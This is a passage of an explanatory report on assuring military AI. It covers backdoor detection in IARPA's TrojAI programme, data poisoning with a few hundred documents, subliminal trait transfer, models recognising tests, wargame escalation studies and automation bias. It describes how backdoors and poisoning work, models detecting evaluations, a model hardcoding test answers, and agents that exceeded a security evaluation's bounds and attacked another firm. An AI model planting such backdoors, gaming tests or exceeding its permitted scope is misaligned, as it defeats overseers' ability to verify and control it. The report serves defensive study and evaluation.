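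A buyer cannot know which of these experimental models a deployed model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are too easy to audit, because brief training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, while faults from ordinary training may be more spread out. The scoring was also generous because it allowed ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would have reported one in a harmless model.

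Auditors often report false problems even when they perform well. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded audit of 32 models that make predictions about patients. The auditor, a language model, could only submit cases and see the predictions, and it found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many other problems that the researchers could not confirm when they checked them against the model. Some of the unexpected relationships it reported were in the models, but they held in later patients no more often than relationships found by a conventional statistical search.

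The clinical models are more like a program that predicts engine failures than a chatbot. Such a program typically takes a short list of measurements, so an auditor can change one at a time and see how the prediction changes. The 96% figure is therefore a reasonable sign that militaries could audit programs of this kind the same way, provided they have staff to check each reported flaw. It is weak evidence that the method would work on image recognisers, whose inputs are far harder to explore, or on language models, which accept any question.

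### The TrojAI programme

The largest government effort to inspect trained models looked for backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests. A test team trained large sets of models, some clean and some with a backdoor. Research teams wrote programs to detect the backdoors, and the test team ran those programs on models the researchers had never seen. The contests began with image classifiers and moved on to language, simple game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models.

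Two approaches did best. One examines the weights for statistical oddities, usually after training on examples of clean and backdoored models. The other tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a change to the input that reliably forces a particular answer. The main measure was the probability that a detector would give a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

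| Type of model | Examining the weights (one team) | Reconstructing the trigger (best team in each round) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | not listed | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 0.95 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | not listed | 1.00 |

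These are good scores, but the contests contained a far higher share of backdoored models than a military is likely to encounter. In one image round, half of the 288 models supplied for training the detectors had a backdoor. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and a military uses it to screen 1,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. The detector would flag nine of the ten, along with 99 clean models. Only one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor, and one backdoored model would pass the screening.

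The perfect score for large language models also came from a round in which every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time and used a fixed phrase as its trigger. The test team later reran the four detectors that had scored 1.00 on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Their results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, and most detectors' scores dropped only slightly in a similar experiment on question-answering models. Still, an attacker might be content with a backdoor that works four times in five, and the contest scores may not apply to it.

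Detectors also tended to fit the details of one contest. A detector built for image models often failed on language models, and many were sensitive to changes in how the test team had trained the models. Some clean models set off false alarms because they had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans, since an opponent can exploit them much like a planted trigger. The launcher classifier that relied on roads would be an example. It makes little difference to the commander that nobody planted the fault, but an investigator looking for a saboteur could waste a lot of time on it.

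The programme later also studied how to remove backdoors, partly because work by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors suggested that removing a backdoor might be more practical than finding it. The test team scored each attempt by multiplying the share of the backdoor's effect that it removed by the share of the model's normal performance that it kept. One method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, while the best entry on the report's leaderboard for large language models scored 0.52. The report concludes that defenders cannot be certain a model is free of backdoors even after a successful repair.

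Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models than the perfect contest score would suggest. They call these models a "security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction a conversation takes, and nobody can search through all of those. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion weights, the systems that militaries now want to use. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a dedicated team to attack models before deployment, check where each model came from, filter its inputs and monitor it in use.

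### What interpretability can read

One TrojAI experiment shows both the uses and the limits of sparse autoencoders. Researchers trained them on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor that responded to the word "playfully". Many of the features they examined made sense to a human reader, such as those that became active for words about quantity, the past or music. To look for a feature connected with the backdoor, the researchers compared the features active in passages with the trigger, passages without it, and passages with "talkative", a harmless control word. The backdoored model used somewhat different features when the trigger was present, but differences also appeared for harmless passages, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. A buyer would have less to work with, because the researchers knew the trigger word and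 had a clean model for comparison.

Linear probes are simpler and did much better. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and gives a yes-or-no output. The TrojAI researchers trained probes on backdoored large language models to tell whether a backdoor was active. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Scores averaged 0.998 when the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. However, training a probe requires labelled examples of the backdoor in action, so the method suits a military that already knows a trigger and wants an alarm for it.

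Sheshadri and colleagues did not tell their auditing agent what to look for. One model was biased against laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. But two tools that used only the model's text succeeded in 15, so access to the internals was helpful but not necessary in this case.

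An auditor may read a feature correctly and still miss the fault. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A third tool shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these, so its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

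All of these experiments used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether a tool that helps find them will also help find behaviours that arise naturally. For now, interpretability is most useful for raising suspicions that testers can check. If a feature for roads became active whenever the launcher classifier reported a launcher, a tester would know to try pictures of launchers in fields. Finding no such feature would prove little, because the autoencoder might have split the idea of a road among several features or failed to learn it. Certifying that a large model contains nothing harmful would require a complete list of what it has learned, and none of the tools can produce one.

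### Two hundred and fifty documents

Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a dishonest supplier. An honest supplier can also deliver a model with a backdoor if it trains the model on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the attack harder as models and their training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

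Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

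The same held in the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models, so they would have passed ordinary acceptance tests.

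Spot checks of the training data would be unlikely to help. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models were trained on around 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Automatic filters can check every document, but they can catch the poisoned ones only if their designers know roughly what to look for.

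It is less clear how much of this would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training persists through the safety training that suppliers add before release, and the earlier studies they cite were inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and a backdoor that made an agent sabotage a particular task might need more examples. Their largest model is small compared with current frontier models, although the trend they found gives no reason to expect size alone to protect a larger one. A military has most control over the later stage, when it or a contractor adapts a purchased model with a few thousand examples. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply such data and that an attacker could infiltrate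 them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A buyer might read all of the training data. This would have worked in the launcher case, because the roads were visible in the pictures. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which a buyer would miss even after reading all of the data.

One experiment used two copies of the same language model. The researchers instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away any answer that contained something other than numbers and trained the other copy, the student, on the rest. This training didn't include the instruction or any mention of owls, yet the student often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal. One proposed explanation is that a model uses the same weights for all its words and numbers, so an instruction that makes "owl" more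 likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training a student with nearly identical weights to produce those numbers then makes "owl" more likely too. Researchers still disagree about whether this fully explains the result.

Researchers have also disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a popular money-saving training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. In their experiments the effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none, not far above the 9% before training.

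*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each add-on. The smallest add-ons, rather than the medium-size ones, now produced the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights could also transmit the preference, but it took far more data. The sceptics were therefore right that the effect depends on the training method, but small add-ons and large data sets are both common, and a supplier could choose either without thinking about hidden traits.

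Feng and colleagues also discuss two related effects that are more worrying for a buyer. In one, a teacher with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests. A filter and a second language model, told what to look for, remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference, but a student trained on the remaining answers still acquires it. Later investigators found that careful readers can often spot faint traces of the preference in those answers. In the other, someone selects examples from an existing public data set according to how well they fit a bias, and training on the selection transmits the bias. An inspector could confirm that every example was genuine and still miss the bias in how the examples were chosen.

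The effect also occurs with images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden preferences can pass between models that handle both pictures and words, through a visual number task unrelated to the preference.

Suppliers increasingly train models on the output of other models, so a military that inspects only the training data misses part of a model's history. It also needs to know which models wrote, filtered or selected the data. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up traits from a teacher model's output, even when that output is only numbers. Learning through numbers is strongest when both models come from the same original model, and weak at best otherwise, so it would be useful for the military to ask about the models' origins when negotiating a contract. The answer would also help guide testing, because a fault in the teacher is a reason to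 test the student for the same fault.

The experiments mostly tested simple preferences that researchers had planted on purpose, for an animal, a country or a religion. Most of the student models were small and open, although Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The experiments do not show that a subtle tactical bias would pass from one model to another as easily, or that any fielded military model has picked up a trait this way. Some of Feng and colleagues' student models gave an unrelated answer when asked directly about a favourite animal, then mentioned the planted animal when asked for a short story. A tester who only asks a model about its preferences could therefore miss them.

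### Models that recognise tests

All of this evidence, like the test scores that militaries rely on, rests on the assumption that a model behaves the same way under examination as it does in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier language models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. If a model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are no longer a reliable guide to its behaviour in use.

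Tests can provide much less evidence if a model behaves differently when it detects them. Suppose a language model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, but it detects that 290 of them are tests and never fails when it detects a test. Only the other ten trials are then evidence of its behaviour in use, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate there is about 26% instead of 1%. The testers would not know which ten they were. The model would be like one with a backdoor triggered by the absence of a test, even though nobody had planted it.

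More trials of the same kind would not solve this, but trials that are harder for models to recognise as tests might. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' benchmark mixes records of tests with records of real use. It was designed to measure how well each model recognises tests and how easily models identify particular ones. A military could check its own trials in the same way and discard the scenarios that models identify most easily. It could also build trials from real staff work, with the original formatting, errors and irrelevant detail.

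Models can also surprise their developers during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside the bounds of a security evaluation and attacked another firm, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its agents.

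## Language models tested in simulated crises and military planning

In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders and act out a conflict. To learn how a language model would behave in a crisis, researchers usually give it one of these roles and record its choices. They do not examine its weights or internal activity, so they learn what the model did under the game's conditions but not why. How these models behave now matters in practice because US forces used language models during the 2026 Iran war.

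### Escalation

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of one language model play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day every nation picked actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran the game ten times for each of five models from each of three starting points: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They gave an action −2 points if it reduced tension, 0 if it was routine, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation's score for the day was the total. The neutral world produced these averages:

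| Model | Violent actions per game | Nuclear actions per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks, although the game began without an attack. In some games the score of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 jumped by more than half in one day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps.

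The score is a weak guide to danger because it adds up everything a nation does. GPT-4 used no violence but scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, mainly because it took about three times as many actions. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4-Base, even though GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base is not typical of products in use because it never had the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. But its results suggest that much of GPT-4's restraint came from that training.

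Another language model, always GPT-3.5, acted as referee and described the consequences of each day's actions. Some of the escalation may have come from this referee rather than the players. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this problem among five ways such games can fail.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in harsher scenarios. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne ranked the actions on a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight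 options that conceded something to the opponent.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other two models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have thought it by far the most restrained of the three. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

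The game's design caused some of the escalation. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and this happened at least once in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less extreme move and the program raised it. Gemini chose all-out war once. Payne's count of all-out wars includes the raised moves, and his figures for tactical nuclear use may include some too. The game also had a winner and a loser, which gave the models little reason to concede anything.

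*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger but simpler test, produced different results. The test, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers changed the state and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a state to do nothing forceful, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers.

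Part of the gap arises because Payne counted nuclear use per game, while Jensen and colleagues counted it per answer. Payne's average game had about 16 turns, and so about 31 choices by the two players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The remaining difference could come from the accidents, the deadlines, the models or an opponent that keeps escalating. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a change of version does not explain the difference for that model. A military that relied on only one of the studies would form a very different view of GPT-5.2 depending on which it chose.

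### Human experts and repeated answers

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. The experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president through two rounds. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times in each set-up, with one model writing a whole team's discussion. The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, ten with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-4o, but with 48 human teams they could have missed moderate differences.

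The models were poor at imitating particular people. The discussions they wrote contained hardly any real disagreement, and their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Instructions could also have effects that an officer would be unlikely to expect. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities as protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation than when it left them out. The first priority may have influenced it most.

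Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, adapted that game, in which players chose from a list, and let five models write their advice freely. They put the same question to a model 20 times, compared every pair of answers, and repeated the exercise 20 times per model. They scored each pair by computer, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they altered other texts and scored the changes. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference. All five models' advice varied far more than a change of wording could explain. GPT-4 varied most, although the same version had been the least violent model in Rivera and colleagues'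 game.

Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A military could set it to zero, but two officers would still phrase the same question differently. Even at zero, rewording a question without changing its meaning could change the answers of most of the models more than a temperature above zero had.

Newer models still give different answers to the same prompt. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to a prompt agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. A model can be consistent without being cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear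 use most often.

Human advisers might not agree any better. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and two competent officers can reasonably give different advice. A commander with two advisers hears both opinions, but one answer from a model doesn't show what the next run would produce. Asking the model several times takes little effort and would at least reveal the disagreement.

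### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on battle planning, where officers can judge whether a plan would work. Its 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments compared software with human staffs. The first used "agentic AI" tools that coders had built in two weeks. The Air Force said the tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Agentic tools can combine several kinds of program, so the DASH results can't be attributed to language models alone.

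In the second experiment the software produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but officials differed in how they described the plans' quality. Air University's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, said the software was about as accurate as humans. It added that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future and that not all of them would work (Breaking Defense, 2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release.

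Both accounts can be true. Software can match human accuracy and still produce many bad plans if humans also produce many. The number of plans also makes the bad ones hard to find. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of one vendor's solutions were valid, about 1,800 were not, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours. In practice, staff would review only a small selection, so safety would depend on how the software ranked its plans and how carefully people read the top ones.

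In the third experiment, which produced the best figures, human staffs took about 19 minutes to make their plans, of which 48% were viable, while the software took less than a minute and the best machine tools reached 97%, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Comparing the best machines with typical humans favours the machines, but the gap is wide enough that they probably did have an advantage. Viability was also judged on paper, without an enemy trying to disrupt the plans.

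Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, said his team had observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. How reassuring Ohlund's statement is depends on how many plans people checked and how closely. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 30 plans would still be consistent with an error rate of 10%. Subtle errors are also the easiest for a hurried reviewer to miss, especially one who tends to trust the machine.

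### From the game to a war

A wargame has no real casualties, and a model may treat it as fiction. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but frontier models can often recognise a test. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study faced no real stakes either, so comparing them with the models is fairer than comparing a game with a real crisis. Payne's results are harder to apply to a war. According to Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), nobody can extrapolate them to the real world, because the scenarios were extreme, and top-tier models might have behaved differently.

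The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's rate of recommending nuclear threats or strikes rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models did not change significantly. Changing the country had a larger effect. The average rate across the models was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since nuclear states have different doctrines. Sensitivity to prompts makes any single percentage unreliable, and it also matters for military use because officers will write prompts too. A fielded system adds its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues want evaluators to test each one separately.

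Suppliers have since replaced the models tested in the 2024 studies, and findings about one generation may not hold for the next. In CSIS's earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, the United States had the lowest rate of nuclear recommendations of any country. The two benchmarks asked different questions, so the different results may not reflect any change in the models.

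A military could predict such changes better if it knew what caused the behaviour. Rivera and colleagues suspect that models learn to escalate from academic writing about international relations, which focuses on escalation. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline approached, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed neighbours, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation is unknown.

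The models' written reasoning is weak evidence of how they think, and readers can easily misjudge it. Payne collected about 780,000 words of it and treats it as direct evidence. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strategic strike, then forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne presents this as a failure to act on a danger Gemini had identified. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident program turned into all-out war, so Gemini's forecast was close to GPT-5.2's actual choice.

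Matlin accepts the use of open-ended wargames to look for failures in a model, but not as proof that it is safe to rely on. An assurance case also needs an argument connecting the evidence to a real war, which the games don't provide, so their percentages can't be treated as forecasts. This matters much less when a buyer compares models, because all of them faced the same prompts and artificial conditions.

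The differences between models are large. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly. Country of origin did not predict how escalatory a model was, since the two most escalatory models, GLM and DeepSeek, and the least escalatory, ERNIE, all come from Chinese developers. Models from the same supplier can also differ. In a 2024 game, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 launched nuclear attacks while its GPT-4 used no violence. A buyer therefore cannot assume that one model will behave like another, even an earlier one from the same supplier. A result on one task also does not reliably predict the result on another. On whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, no two models differed significantly. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

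## How soldiers and officers judge AI systems

Most military AI advises a person, who can act on the advice or reject it. That person protects against the model's mistakes only by rejecting the advice that is wrong. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them advice of known quality and recording what they do with it, which does not require examining the model's weights. Few researchers have run such tests with soldiers, and most of the work described here comes from the United States.

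### How much reliance a system deserves

There are four possible outcomes when a system gives advice:

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **The user overrides it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. People's reliance on a system is calibrated if they follow its output where it is dependable and check or reject its output where it isn't.

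Trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little have both cost lives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two Patriot missile accidents in 2003, which killed three people, partly to a faulty automated aid and a habit of leaving the automatic settings on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error in 1988, when the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and shot the airliner down.

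How far to rely on a system depends on the harm each error does as well as on the system's accuracy. Let p be the chance that a particular detection is right, b the harm done by ignoring a correct detection and c the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting on the detection does less harm on average when

p > c / (b + c)

If destroying a civilian lorry is ten times as bad as letting a missile launcher escape, an officer should act on a detection only if the chance that it is right exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The launcher classifier meets that threshold in its home region, where 95% of its detections are right, but not in the new region, where half are. If destroying the lorry is thirty times as bad, the threshold rises to about 97%, and the officer should not act on the classifier alone in either region.

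Even in the home region, 95% is the right value for p only if half of the vehicles are launchers, as in the tests. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, only about 16% of the detections are correct, even though the classifier works as well as before. An officer who knew only the test score would rely on the detections far too much. Rejecting more detections at random would not help. With the original half-and-half mix, it would discard 19 correct detections for every wrong one.

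### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised five times with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct.

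People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. They estimate that people switched their answer after the AI's advice 20% of the time at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They think beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits. If that is right, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on AI more without making them better at judging it.

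However, these figures count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance, since there were two possible answers. Participants who could beat chance on their own would have done best to ignore it, though they could not have known this beforehand. The experiment therefore shows who defers to AI, but not who would rely on a good system to the right degree.

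In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
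| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds. Kahn and colleagues also estimate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, which is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead on this task.

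The last row of the table is much less informative, because the study seems to have counted cadets as rejecting the AI's advice when it matched their own correct answer and they kept that answer. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to take good advice. But the advice was correct in roughly 258 of the cadets' rounds, so 229 refusals would mean that they rejected correct advice 89% of the time. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, so in most of these rounds the advice probably matched the answer they had already given.

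A rough correction makes the cadets look better. If their first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer about 59 times, and the cadets accepted it about 29 times, or half the time. Wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer about 199 times, and they accepted it 20 times, or about 10% of the time. These estimates are sensitive to how often the advice was right, but they suggest that the cadets could tell good advice from bad.

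Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), while this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-founded confidence. But in the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to its performance. Outside the laboratory, extensive testing is usually some evidence that a system is reliable, but only in conditions like those of the tests.

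The reason the cadets did better is unclear. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, which Kahn and colleagues think may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they miss something because the system raised no alarm.

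Accurate systems may be harder to supervise than the one in this experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system get 99 detections in a row right has much less reason to check the hundredth closely than someone whose adviser is wrong half the time.

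### Do explanations help?

Users might be better at spotting an AI system's bad answers if they knew why it gave each answer. The US defence research agency DARPA planned a programme on this idea in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write that it aimed to help users understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists what a user should be able to find out, including why the system did one thing rather than another, when it fails and how to correct an error.

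The research teams developed new machine-learning techniques and new ways of presenting explanations, while a separate team used the psychology of explanation to help design the evaluation. They worked on two military problems: intelligence analysis, which uses programs that classify data, and autonomous systems, which learn by trial and error in simulated missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the planned final product as a library of tools that others could use to build explainable systems.

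*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes evaluations that measured whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. An explanation can raise one of these and lower another. If a false caption appeared under each of the launcher classifier's detections, operators would probably trust the classifier more, understand it less and make more mistakes in the new region. More trust is therefore good only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

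Experiments from the same period had mixed results. One tested two kinds of explanation in four arrangements. The first kind showed which parts of the input had influenced the AI, and the second showed which rewards it predicted for its actions. Some arrangements had clear strengths, but none was best overall. A later experiment added a structured routine modelled on the after-action review, in which soldiers go over an exercise to establish what happened and why. People who used the routine found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning than people who had only the explanations, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

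This suggests that explanations work better when people have to do something with them. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti. In that review, the most effective designs made users think critically about an output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

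Ashley Suh of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, warns that developers often call systems explainable without testing them on the people who are supposed to understand them. A military buying an explanation tool could ask for a simple experiment in which operators judge the system's outputs, some known to be wrong, with and without the explanations. The experiment would measure how many errors they caught and how many correct outputs they rejected.

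### What officers say they trust

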